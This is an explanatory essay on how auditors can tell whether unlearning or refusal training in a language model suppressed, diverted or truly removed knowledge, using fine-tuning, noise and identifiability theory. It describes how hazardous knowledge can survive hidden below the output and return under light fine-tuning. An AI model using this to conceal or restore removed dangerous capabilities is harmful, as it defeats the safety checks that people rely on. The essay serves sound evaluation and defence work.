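# Inferring what a training intervention did to a model from its response to later perturbation

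## The question, the three mechanisms and what an auditor can see

Developers often train a finished large language model further to remove something from it, such as advice on building weapons or a private person's address. An intervention is any training or editing meant to stop a model from showing a behaviour or using some knowledge. The usual check on an intervention is to ask the model the unwelcome questions again and see whether it still answers, but a model can stop answering for quite different reasons.

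In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) invented 156 people, assigned each a birth city from a list of twelve, and taught two small language models the cities of 108 of them. Kaleem then chose 48 of those 108 cities as the facts to forget and made two versions of each model. For the first, Kaleem retrained the model from its starting point without any record of the 48 people. For the second, Kaleem took the model that had learned all 108 cities and applied unlearning training only to its upper layers, which left the lower layers' computation unchanged. Both versions nearly always name the wrong city for the 48 people, so ordinary testing cannot distinguish them, even though the second version still holds the facts below the layers that changed and the retrained version lacks them.

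Someone with both models on their own machine could inspect their internals, but an outside auditor usually can't. The question is whether such an auditor could tell the two apart by fine-tuning each a little, or adding noise, and watching whether the missing answers come back. A deliberate later change of this kind is a perturbation. The response trajectory is the behaviour measured repeatedly as the perturbation grows or the training continues. No study appears to have sorted models into all the candidate mechanisms from response trajectories alone, so each piece of evidence addresses only part of the problem.

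### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The weights are the numbers that define this calculation. Training sets them, and they then stay the same from one prompt to the next. The activations are the intermediate results of the calculation, which differ with each prompt. A fact the model has learned, such as a person's birth city, is stored in the weights, usually spread over many of them, and shows up in the activations when a prompt requires it.

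Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Training computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the desired output a low probability, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower it. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many people train a low-rank adapter instead. *LoRA* (2021) introduced this method, which freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to each layer, whose product acts as a correction to the layer's original weight matrix. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this can cut the number of trainable values by a factor of 10,000. An adapter can change a model only in restricted ways, so "we fine-tuned it" may describe rather different perturbations.

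### Suppression, rerouting and removal

In suppression, the model still computes the capability, but something at or near the output blocks its expression. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* gives a harmless example. When the experimenters switched off a single internal feature tied to French in Google's Gemma 3, the model stopped producing French but still understood it and kept its general reasoning ability.

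If an auditor later fine-tunes a suppressed model, the behaviour should return quickly, because training only has to weaken the block and can leave what lies behind it unchanged. The behaviour should also return broadly, so training on a few of the blocked answers should bring back others too. This return of forgotten items that were not in the relearning data is called held-out recovery. Even training on unrelated material might be enough, if it trains the model to answer plainly.

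Rerouting also leaves the capability intact, but inputs that used to reach it now produce a different internal state. The main example is the circuit breaker, which Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) as an alternative to teaching refusals. Their training changes the model's activations on harmful text until they point in a direction unrelated to the original one. The later layers then can't turn those activations into a useful continuation.

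Here too, fine-tuning should bring the behaviour back with less training than learning it from scratch would take, and the behaviour should also return on held-out items, because the diverted inputs share a diversion. If the definitions predict any difference from suppression, it is in which training data restores the behaviour. A diversion acts on particular inputs, so training that never includes such inputs should do little to change it, while a few examples from the diverted topic might undo much of it. This expectation is weak, because unrelated training can disturb a diversion by accident, and a block near the output can be triggered by an equally narrow set of inputs. On the definitions alone, suppression and rerouting look like the hardest mechanisms for an auditor to tell apart.

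Removal means that the information is no longer in the weights, so the model needs as much training to relearn it as a model that never had it. Only retraining without the data is sure to achieve this. If an auditor fine-tunes such a model on 24 of Kaleem's 48 birth cities, it should learn those 24 at the ordinary speed and do no better than guessing on the other 24, because one invented person's birthplace can't be inferred from another's. The prediction depends on this independence. If the forgotten material were organic chemistry, learning half of it would help the model infer the rest, so recovery of the held-out half would be little proof that the information was still in the weights.

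A single intervention can involve more than one of these mechanisms. It might delete some facts and block others, or weaken a trace and then hide what is left. The informal research note *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* attributes the effect of RMU, a well-known unlearning method, partly to a shallow mechanism and partly to a deeper one. For a real model, the right answer may be that the intervention suppressed most of the facts and deleted some.

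The literature does not use these terms consistently. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe refusal as "routing" in the last layers, where an intact internal representation of harm leads either to a refusal or to an answer. By the definitions above, that is suppression. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) separates "suppression-based" methods, which lower the probability of the text to be forgotten, from "refusal-based" methods, which train a polite substitute answer. These labels describe how the model is trained, and either method could leave the knowledge intact but blocked.

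*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), ranks unlearning in three levels. The lowest, "behavioral suppression", covers any model that does not produce the targeted content under standard prompts, including rerouted models. The middle level, "representation-level attenuation", describes how much a trace has weakened and matches none of the mechanisms here. The highest, "true forgetting", corresponds to removal.

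Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, sort methods by what their designers intend, and warn that their categories overlap. They classify a method called LUNAR as refusal because the model ends up saying that it can't answer, but its mechanism is rerouting, since it redirects the internal activations of the forgotten prompts towards a region associated with inability.

### The never-taught reference

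Calling knowledge "removed" requires a standard of comparison. A model might score 10 per cent on purpose-built questions about a forgotten topic, when any model ignorant of the topic would score 25 per cent. It may have lost the knowledge, or it may be guessing badly. The natural standard is the never-taught reference, a matched model trained in the same way but without the target material.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim at this standard, and they give it a formal statement. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the part to forget, and $R$ everything else. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so retraining on $R$ produces a spread of possible models rather than one. Write $\Theta_R$ for the random result of retraining and $\Theta'$ for the result of unlearning. Approximate unlearning then requires

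$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le \tau ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ denotes the probability distribution of each result, Dist is some measure of the difference between distributions, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be the same.

Yoon and colleagues allow Dist to compare either the weights or the behaviour. The choice matters a lot for an audit by perturbation, because two models can agree on every prompt in a fixed list and still react differently to an hour of fine-tuning. Removal, as used here, requires them to react the same way too.

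*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses the reference to judge a model's outputs. It fine-tunes one model on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. It fine-tunes a second model, the "retain model", on the remaining authors only. For every question about the forgotten authors, it computes the probability each model assigns to wrong answers relative to a paraphrase of the right one. A statistical test then checks whether the two models' ratios could come from the same distribution. If the test easily tells them apart, forgetting has failed, whichever direction the unlearned model deviates in.

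The direction of the difference matters because a model can fall short of the standard by knowing too little. Yoon and colleagues note that a retrained model may still give partly correct or sensible answers, which a blanket refusal never does. They also describe a model trained on mathematical reasoning data that its developer had no right to use. Making the model fail those particular problems doesn't show that it meets the standard, because it may still solve hard problems of the same kind. That is acceptable only if a model retrained without the data could solve them too.

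The reference model has a second use when the test is fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can itself teach a model the answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues showed in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model, so an answer that "returns" may have come from the test. Running the same fine-tuning on a model that was never taught the answer shows how much of the recovery is ordinary learning.

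Very slow relearning does not show that a model's information is gone, since its developer may have trained it to resist relearning. In *DETER* (2026), researchers pretrained models of up to a billion weights on data with the medical documents filtered out, and for some of them added a step that suppressed medical knowledge during that training. Those models were substantially harder to teach medicine by later fine-tuning than models with filtering alone, so resistance to relearning can exceed what ignorance alone produces.

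The reference also requires a second training run, and preferably several, because runs differ by chance (Kaleem trained three). This is easy when adding invented facts to a small model, but close to prohibitive when pretraining a commercial one.

### The interventions and what they optimise

The experiments use a handful of training methods with different objectives, but no objective determines the mechanism. For example, a model trained to make an answer less probable could do so by deleting the answer, blocking it at the last layer, or diverting the question.

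Refusal training fine-tunes the model on pairs of an unwelcome question $q$ and a refusal $r$. It minimises $-\log p_\theta(r\mid q)$, where $p_\theta$ is the probability assigned by the model with weights $\theta$. This makes "I cannot help with that" the likely reply. Maini and colleagues apply this to facts, using a hundred variants of "I do not know" as the target and a second loss term to maintain performance on everything else. Developers can also train on preferences, raising the probability of a refusal relative to an answer to the same question.

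Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Where training lowers the loss on a set of texts, gradient ascent raises it on the forget set $S_F$, so the correct answers become less and less probable. Gradient difference adds a counterweight, the usual loss on a retain set $S_R$ of material the model should keep:

$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(S_F) + L(S_R).$$

Minimising this expression pushes the forgotten answers down and holds the retained ones up.

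Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*. Gradient ascent has no floor: it goes on pushing at full strength against an answer that is already improbable. NPO replaces it with a loss that levels off. For a prompt $x$ with forgotten answer $y$, it minimises the average over the forget set of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

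where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ sets how soon the push fades. At the start the two probabilities are equal. As the answer becomes rarer than it was in the original, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the pressure goes with it. When $\beta$ approaches zero the method turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues name the retrained model as their goal, though no retrained model enters the formula; the only fixed point in it is the original model, which knows the answer.

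Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on activations instead of answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it together with a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The first version went by another name, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning, and steered the model towards a "novice" state, computed from the difference between prompts such as "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" some topic. In the later form, which *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes, the target is a random direction $u$, drawn once and then held fixed. With $h_\ell(x)$ for the activations at a chosen layer $\ell$, the loss is

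$$\lVert h_\ell(x_f) - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\lVert h_\ell(x_r) - h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x_r)\rVert^2 .$$

The first term pushes the activations on forget text $x_f$ towards the random vector scaled by a constant $c$. The second term keeps the activations on retain text $x_r$ close to their values in the original model, and $\alpha$ balances the two.

Circuit breakers grew out of RMU. Zou and colleagues found the random target unnecessary and instead moved the activations away from their original directions. Their rerouting loss on harmful text is the cosine similarity between the old and new activations, with negative values set to zero. It reaches its minimum when the two are at right angles, and moving them further apart doesn't lower it. As in RMU, a retain term penalises any change to the activations on harmless text. Training begins with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends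 with equal weight on both terms. They train the change as a low-rank adapter.

### Probes and AUROC

Researchers with access to a model's activations often use a linear probe to test whether the model still holds a fact it doesn't state. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The researcher records the activations at one layer for many prompts and trains a simple classifier to predict the answer from a weighted sum of them. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, that layer carries the information, whatever the model outputs. *The WMDP Benchmark* includes such a test because an unlearned model might retain hazardous knowledge without revealing it in its answers. The experimenters trained the probe on half the questions and scored it on the other half. Kaleem also scored each invented person only with probes that had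 seen no prompt about that person. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it rules out only a simple linear reading at that layer, and the information could still be there in a form the probe can't read.

A common measure for comparing an unlearned model with a never-taught one is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If each model has one score for each of Kaleem's 48 forgotten people, there are 2,304 ways to pair a score from one model with a score from the other. AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the unlearned model has the higher score, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the models can't be told apart by this score. A value of 1 means the unlearned model's score is higher in every pair, and 0 means it is lower in every pair, which separates the models equally well.

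### Levels of access

How much of this an auditor can do depends on the access the developer gives. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators can often only send prompts and read replies. Each further level of access gives the auditor something more to measure or perturb.

| Access | What the auditor can measure | Perturbations it permits |
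|---|---|---|
| Outputs alone | The text of the replies | Changes to the input: rewording, translation, added context |
| Output probabilities | Also how probable the model makes each token, including answers it does not print | The same changes to the input |
| Fine-tuning access | Outputs before and after training, sometimes with probabilities | Training on data of the auditor's choice, by the provider's procedure |
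| Full weights | Everything, activations included | Training with any loss; noise in the weights; quantization (storing the weights at lower precision); pruning (setting some weights to zero); edits to activations |

Output probabilities don't allow any new perturbation, but they make every measurement more precise. If one model gives the forgotten city a probability of 5 per cent and another gives it one in a million, both will still have some other city as their most likely answer. With text alone, the auditor would need many samples to see the difference. Fine-tuning access is the lowest level at which the auditor can change the model itself. To measure a trajectory, the auditor has to test versions saved at different points in training or run several jobs of increasing length. Real services also limit what users may train. Noise, quantization and pruning require the weights, so an outsider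 can get results from those tests only if the developer runs them on request.

These levels are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box, but documents define them differently. Black-box access here means inputs and outputs only, sometimes with output probabilities. Charnock and colleagues count output probabilities and fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, and fine-tuning with a custom loss as white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also counts sampling probabilities as grey-box, but classifies fine-tuning as "outside-the-box" access, along with training data, documentation and source code. Outside-the-box access matters for this problem because building a never-taught reference requires the training data and the recipe, which an auditor could lack even with all the weights of the finished model.

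## What identification theory says about reading a mechanism from responses

Engineers already have a theory for much of the auditor's problem, called system identification. It covers how to infer a system's internal structure from its inputs and outputs, such as working out how an aircraft handles from a recording of the pilot's controls and the plane's motion. Biologists use the same methods on cells. An attempt can fail because the data are too few or too noisy, in which case more or better data helps. It can also fail because different internal structures would produce exactly the same data, and collecting more data of the same kind can't resolve that.

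### Structural identifiability

In *On Structural Identifiability*, Bellman and Åström (1970) asked how much input-output measurements can reveal about a system's internal structure, and which experiments would determine its internal couplings uniquely. They introduced the concept of structural identifiability, which a model has if perfect, unlimited data would leave only one possible value for each unknown parameter. If a model lacks this property, even such data cannot determine all its parameters.

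The simplest failure is

$$y = a\cdot b\cdot u ,$$

where the experimenter chooses $u$, measures $y$, and wants to know $a$ and $b$. Suppose $u=1$ gives $y=6$. Then $a=2$ and $b=3$ would fit, but so would $a=1$ and $b=6$, or $a=12$ and $b=\tfrac12$. Trying $u=10$ gives 60, which fits all the same pairs. The data fix the product $ab$ and nothing else. If $a$ is how strongly a model holds a fact and $b$ is how freely its last layers let the fact out, a score near zero could come from either factor. (Pairs with the same product can still learn at different speeds, which gives an auditor who can train the model some hope.)

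The definition also works for a single quantity of interest. In *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026), $\theta$ stands for all the unknown parameters, $\Phi$ for the map from parameters and starting state to outputs, and $h$ for any quantity computed from the parameters by ordinary arithmetic. Leaving the starting state out of the notation, $h$ is globally identifiable if, for almost every true $\theta$ and every alternative $\tilde\theta$,

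$$\Phi(\tilde\theta)=\Phi(\theta)\ \Rightarrow\ h(\tilde\theta)=h(\theta).$$

In the example above, $h=ab$ passes and $h=a$ fails. A quantity is locally but not globally identifiable if the data narrow it to a finite number of values greater than one. If $y=a^2u$ and the data give $a^2=9$, then $a$ is 3 or −3. The looser requirement helps an auditor, because whether training suppressed or removed a capability is a far coarser question than what all the weights are.

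Data can determine some of a model's parameters but not others. *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps* (2026) gives a predator-prey example. The prey multiply at a rate $r$, the predators die at a rate $m$, and a number $a$ sets how fast each predator catches prey. The observer sees only an unknown one-to-one function of the number of predators. Perfect data still determine $r$ and $m$ but not $a$, because twice as many predators, each catching prey half as fast, could produce the same observations through a different function. The relation between a test score and the strength of a stored fact is similarly unknown. An auditor may therefore be better able to measure how fast a behaviour returns than how much of it was there.

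### Hidden states and equivalent systems

Most systems have some memory, so their output depends on earlier inputs as well as the present one. The standard linear description is

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is a list of $n$ internal numbers that the experimenter doesn't see. The matrix $A$ determines how they change without input, $B$ how the input affects them, and $C$ how they produce the output. If the system starts at zero and receives a single input of 1, the outputs that follow are $CB$, $CAB$, $CA^2B$ and so on. Because the system is linear, these values also determine its response to every other input.

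Now take any invertible matrix $T$ and describe the hidden state by $z=Tx$ instead of $x$. The three matrices become $TAT^{-1}$, $TB$ and $CT^{-1}$, and the outputs become

$$CT^{-1}\,(TAT^{-1})^k\,TB = CA^kB .$$

The triples $(A,B,C)$ and $(TAT^{-1},TB,CT^{-1})$ differ internally but have the same input-output behaviour, because every $T$ cancels with a $T^{-1}$. With only one hidden number, $T$ is a scale factor that multiplies $B$ and divides $C$, as in the $ab$ problem.

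An experimenter can choose between such systems only by using prior knowledge. Travis and Haddock (1981), in *On Structural Identification*, base their test on the fact that a completely controllable and completely observable system is identifiable if and only if it is not algebraically equivalent to any other system. Every $T$ gives an equivalent system, so in practice "any other system" has to mean any other system that the experimenter's assumptions allow. Someone who knows $B$ and $C$ exactly, and knows that certain entries of $A$ are zero, may have ruled out every $T$ except the one that changes nothing. Knowing $A$ alone is never enough, because rescaling all the hidden numbers by the same factor leaves $A$ unchanged.

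The two conditions in that result matter as well. A system is controllable if inputs can drive its hidden state anywhere, and observable if the outputs over time would distinguish any two starting states. Consider a system with two hidden numbers, where

$$p_{t+1}=0.5\,p_t+u_t,\qquad q_{t+1}=0.9\,q_t,\qquad y_t=p_t+q_t .$$

No input reaches $q$. If $q$ starts at zero, it stays there, and the 0.9 could be any number without changing the output. If $q$ starts elsewhere, the experimenter can watch it decay but can't influence it. Now suppose the input does feed into $q$ but the output is $p_t$ alone. Then $q$ changes, but the output doesn't reflect it. As *Examining the impact of forcing function inputs on structural identifiability* (2024) points out, no choice of input can identify a parameter that doesn't affect the measured outputs. The experimenter has to measure something else or change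 the model.

In a finished language model that takes prompts and returns replies, a perfectly blocked fact is like this second $q$. It might affect many activations without changing any reply, so no list of prompts could distinguish the model from one that never learned the fact.

Fine-tuning helps because it turns the model into a different kind of system, in which the hidden state is the weights, the inputs are batches of training data, and the outputs are test scores as training goes on. The intervention's effects are in the starting state, so the auditor needs to know whether that state is observable, meaning whether two sets of weights that agree on every test today would give different scores after the same training. In a linear system, the choice of input couldn't affect the answer, because a known input's contribution adds to the output and the experimenter can subtract it. Neural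 network training is not linear, so one fine-tuning dataset may expose a difference that another leaves hidden.

Some differences between weights never show in a model's responses, and an auditor needn't worry about them. If someone renumbers the neurons in a layer and moves their weights to match, the network computes the same function by the same mechanism, and standard training changes it in the same way.

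### Inputs that vary enough

An experimenter who never varies the input learns little about even an identifiable system. For example, one system might follow $y_{t+1}=0.5y_t+0.5u_t$ and another $y_{t+1}=0.9y_t+0.1u_t$. If both start at 1 and the input stays at 1, both outputs stay at 1. When the input drops to zero, the first output falls to 0.5 and the second to 0.9 at the next step.

The technical term for an input that varies enough is persistently exciting. Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues (2005), in *A note on persistency of excitation*, define it by cutting the input into overlapping windows of length $L$ and writing them side by side as the columns of a matrix:

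$$\begin{pmatrix} u_1 & u_2 & \cdots & u_{T-L+1}\\ u_2 & u_3 & \cdots & u_{T-L+2}\\ \vdots & \vdots & & \vdots\\ u_L & u_{L+1} & \cdots & u_T\end{pmatrix}.$$

A single input is persistently exciting of order $L$ if no row of this matrix is a linear combination of the others. A constant input has order 1 however long it lasts, since every row repeats the first. An input that alternates between 1 and −1 also has order 1, because its second row is the first with the signs reversed.

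Their theorem concerns controllable linear systems with $n$ hidden numbers. If the input is persistently exciting of order $L+n$, the recorded windows of length $L$ span every window of that length that the system could produce. Willems and colleagues call the extra $n$ somewhat surprising, since it means the order of excitation must exceed the length of the windows under study. If the windows are long enough, the record then completely specifies the laws of the system. By their formula, a system with one input, one output and two hidden numbers needs only nine exact measurements if the input is rich enough, while a million measurements under a constant input would leave it undetermined.

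*Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (Cipresso, 2026) applies these ideas to psychology. It proposes treating a person as a system with a hidden state, disturbing that state in a controlled way (in virtual reality, for example), recording the whole trajectory of responses, and fitting a model that would produce the same trajectory. The model passes if its responses to perturbations not used in the fitting are statistically indistinguishable from the person's.

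Cipresso tests the approach on a simulated linear system rather than on people. When the model was fitted to data from varied perturbations, its trajectories differed from the true ones by 0.35 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, compared with 1.62 when the perturbations were nearly constant. This confirms the textbook expectation in a case where the fitted model had the right form, but it can't show whether human behaviour has a form simple enough to recover. Cipresso also defines structural identifiability too strictly, as recovering every parameter. Because of the matrix $T$, the paper's own linear example fails that standard unless something restricts the matrices. The paper's criterion for accepting a fitted model is more sensible, since it compares only responses.

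An auditor who fine-tunes a model on more and more forgotten answers may in effect be applying a constant input. A thousand training steps on one kind of data could reveal less than a hundred on each of several kinds. The theorem of Willems and colleagues doesn't extend to network training, though, so an auditor can't use it to determine how many kinds of data would be enough.

### Noisy data and sloppy models

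Practical identifiability asks whether the available data, with their actual noise, are enough to determine the parameters. *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models* (Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, 2009) illustrates how this differs from structural identifiability with a landscape in which height measures how badly each combination of parameters fits the data. If only the product of two parameters affects the output, and the data put it at 10, then every pair with that product fits equally well, and these pairs form a perfectly flat, endless valley. The valley stays flat however much the noise is reduced, so only a qualitatively new measurement can distinguish the pairs.

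In a practical failure, the landscape has a single lowest point, but in some direction it rises too little to reach the cut-off for ruling values out. More data, better data or better-timed measurements will eventually fix this. To distinguish the two kinds of failure, Raue and colleagues hold one parameter at each of a series of values, refit all the others each time, and plot the best fit achieved. This curve is called the profile likelihood. A flat curve means the failure is structural, while a curve that has a minimum but stays below the cut-off on at least one side means it is practical.

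Raue and colleagues tried this on a model of a signalling pathway that carries messages from a cell's surface to its nucleus. The model had seven unknown parameters and two measured outputs, both in arbitrary units. Four of the parameters were structurally unidentifiable, because without an absolute concentration the data fixed only certain products of them. A fifth, the rate at which a protein enters the nucleus, was practically unidentifiable, because the data gave it a lower limit but no upper one. They then added two hypothetical measurements. Measuring an absolute starting concentration made all four structurally unidentifiable parameters identifiable in principle, although one still had no finite confidence interval. Measuring the ratio between two forms of the protein gave the rate of nuclear entry an upper limit. One measurement can therefore make several parameters structurally identifiable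 and still leave one practically unidentifiable. As *Structural and practical identifiability analysis in bioengineering* emphasises, a model has to be structurally identifiable before it can be practically identifiable.

An audit using Kaleem's invented people could run into practical failure. Suppose an auditor retrains an unlearned model on 24 of the 48 forgotten birth cities and tests it on the other 24. A model that had lost the facts would guess among twelve cities and get about two right. It would get five or more right by luck only 4 per cent of the time, so the auditor might treat five as proof that something survived. But if the intervention had left a weak trace that gave the model a 20 per cent chance of recovering each held-out answer, the model would still score four or less in about 46 per cent of audits. The two mechanisms predict different scores, but 24 questions are too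 few to tell them apart reliably. With 240 questions, the expected scores would be 20 and 48, and mistakes would be rare.

In larger models, many parameters can be hard to infer from behaviour. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) examined 17 published models of biological systems, each with between about ten and more than 200 parameters. In every model, a few combinations of parameters strongly affected behaviour (stiff directions) and many others had almost no effect (sloppy directions). Producing the same change in behaviour typically required moving the parameters more than a thousand times as far along the sloppiest direction as along the stiffest. No clear line separated the combinations that mattered from those that didn't. Even with ideal data (a hundred measurements per parameter, each with 10 per cent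 error), most of the models had many parameters that remained uncertain by more than 100 per cent.

Sloppiness harms predictions much less. Gutenkunst and colleagues describe a growth-factor model with 48 parameters fitted to 68 data points. Each parameter's confidence interval spanned more than a factor of 50, yet the model predicted how cells would respond to new interventions tightly enough to be useful, and experiments confirmed some of the predictions. If language models behave the same way, an auditor who doesn't know which mechanism hid a dangerous capability might still be able to predict how much further training would bring it back. For a decision about releasing a model's weights, that prediction could well be more useful than identifying the mechanism.

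White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) warn in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* that complementary experiments can make details omitted from a mathematical model relevant, so that the model no longer fits the data. Likewise, an auditor who adds weight-noise tests to a set of fine-tuning tests gains a new kind of evidence but also needs to know how noise damages neural networks in general, which the definitions of suppression, rerouting and removal don't cover.

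### The rank theorem for perturbation tests

Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI evaluations that change an input and check whether the output changes as it should. Their example is a model that is shown a video of a falling droplet and a ruler, and reports the droplet's speed. The model might measure the speed, or it might produce a plausible number without using the video.

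They call the system a policy, and consider policies whose output is a product of powers of $n$ positive inputs:

$$\pi(v)=\kappa\, v_1^{\theta_1} v_2^{\theta_2}\cdots v_n^{\theta_n}.$$

These are the log-linear policies. The constant $\kappa$ is positive, and each exponent $\theta_i$ describes how the output depends on one input. An exponent of 0 means that the policy ignores the input, and an exponent of 1 means that doubling the input doubles the output. A perturbation multiplies each input $v_i$ by a chosen factor $a_i$, and the tester records the ratio $r$ of the new output to the old. Taking logarithms gives

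$$\log r=\theta_1\log a_1+\dots+\theta_n\log a_n .$$

After several perturbations, the tester can stack the logarithms of the factors as the rows of a matrix $U$, and the whole record becomes

$$\log \mathbf r = U\theta .$$

Two policies with exponents $\theta$ and $\theta'$ therefore give the same record exactly when $U(\theta-\theta')=0$, that is, when $\theta-\theta'$ lies in the kernel of $U$. The record determines all $n$ exponents only if the kernel contains only the zero vector. This requires at least $n$ perturbations, $n$ of which have linearly independent rows in $U$.

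With two inputs, one can do this by hand. Let $v_1$ be the distance the droplet moves in pixels and $v_2$ the scale in millimetres per pixel, read from the ruler. A policy that uses both correctly has exponents $(1,1)$. A policy that follows the droplet but ignores the ruler has $(1,0)$, and one that always reports the same speed has $(0,0)$.

The first perturbation relabels the ruler so that every pixel appears to cover twice as many millimetres. Its row is $(0,\log 2)$, so the ratio is $2^{\theta_2}$. The policy that measures properly doubles its answer, while the other two don't change theirs. Those two policies' exponents differ by $(1,0)$, which lies in the kernel, so this perturbation can't distinguish between them.

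Changing the label by a factor of 8 doesn't help, because the row becomes $(0,\log 8)$, which is three times $(0,\log 2)$ and has the same kernel. The proper policy's answer now rises eightfold, and the other two still don't change. If the measurements are noisy, a stronger perturbation can make a real response easier to see, but this improves only practical identifiability.

Enlarging the whole picture by a factor of two, including the ruler, doubles the number of pixels the droplet crosses and halves the number of millimetres each pixel covers. The row is therefore $(\log 2,-\log 2)$ and the ratio is $2^{\theta_1-\theta_2}$.

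| Policy | Exponents | Ratio after relabelling the ruler | Ratio after enlarging the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures properly | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Follows the droplet, ignores the ruler | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Always reports the same speed | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Enlarging the picture would not by itself separate the proper policy from the constant one, because both give a ratio of 1. Together, the two perturbations separate all three policies and recover the exponents of any other log-linear policy, with $\theta_2=\log_2 r_1$ and $\theta_1=\log_2 r_1+\log_2 r_2$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the ratios from the two perturbations.

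The title of the paper is slightly stronger than the theorem. When there are two or more exponents, one perturbation can never determine all of them, but it can determine one. For example, relabelling the ruler is enough to determine $\theta_2$, and therefore whether the model uses the ruler. In general, a set of perturbations determines $\theta_i$ whenever some combination of its rows changes only input $i$.

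Khanbayov and colleagues then tried the tests on three vision-language models, using 27 clips. They added a third perturbation, a false statement of the video's frame rate, and ran all three perturbations on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its matrix $U$ had full rank, so by the theorem they should have been able to recover its exponents. But halving the ruler's scale changed the model's answers by an average factor of 0.79, which implies an exponent of 0.33, and doubling it changed them by a factor of 0.81, which implies an exponent of −0.31. No single exponent fits both results, so the model isn't log-linear and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Testing a second size of perturbation could never have separated two log-linear policies, but here it showed that the assumption of log-linearity was false.

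Khanbayov and colleagues mention in passing that a system that ignores an input by accident has the same exponent and produces the same record as one trained to ignore it. For an auditor of training interventions, this is the most important limit. The exponents describe only the function a model computes, not how the model came to compute it. Perturbing the inputs therefore can't distinguish suppression from removal if both produce the same function, so the auditor has to perturb the model itself.

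### From inputs to training mechanisms

Using the theorem with the three mechanisms in place of the inputs is an analogy, and it needs assumptions that the theorem doesn't supply. Three numbers would describe how much of the behaviour's disappearance comes from a block, how much from a diversion, and how much from real loss of information. Each fine-tuning run or dose of noise would supply one row of $U$, and three independent tests would determine all three numbers.

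The auditor would first need to know the rows. Khanbayov and colleagues know theirs because they choose the false label on the ruler. Nobody knows in advance by what factor a hundred steps of fine-tuning weaken a block, or whether they weaken a diversion more. The auditor would have to estimate this from models whose mechanism is already known, and hope that the model under audit responds like them. Rows can be wrong even when they follow from simple physics. An earlier version of the droplet protocol had the wrong sign in the row for the frame rate, which was enough to change the verdict on that input.

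The contributions would also have to add up after taking logarithms. They wouldn't if, for example, a model both diverted the dangerous questions and blocked the answers at the output. Removing only the block would change nothing because the later layers still wouldn't receive the right activations, and removing only the diversion would change nothing because the block would remain. Only a test that weakens both would show a response, which a sum of separate effects can't describe.

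Testing a model by fine-tuning it changes its weights, so a second fine-tuning run on the same copy would measure the effect of both runs. An auditor can avoid this by starting each test from a fresh copy. A false ruler leaves the model unchanged, so the next test starts from the same policy.

The analogy is too pessimistic in one respect. The model changes during fine-tuning, so a longer run isn't just a stronger version of a short one. The shape of the recovery can distinguish two models that reach the same final score, such as one that recovers in a sudden jump and one that climbs slowly.

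If two mechanisms predict the same response to every test that an auditor has run, repeating those tests can't distinguish them. The auditor needs a test for which they predict different responses.

### Choosing among three candidates

Recovering a whole system is much harder than choosing from a short list, as the droplet example shows. Suppose the tester enlarges the picture by a factor of 2 and, in the same test, relabels the ruler by a factor of 8. The distance in pixels doubles, and the millimetres per pixel increase by a factor of 4. The proper policy's answer then increases by a factor of 8, the answer of the policy that ignores the ruler increases by a factor of 2, and the constant policy's answer doesn't change. This single perturbation separates all three candidates, even though $U$ has only one row and can't determine two exponents.

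The short list of candidate mechanisms makes this inference possible, but the verdict can be wrong if the list omits the mechanism the policy actually uses. For example, a policy that ignores the ruler and reports a value proportional to the cube of the pixel distance would also give a ratio of 8, and the tester would mistake it for a proper measurement.

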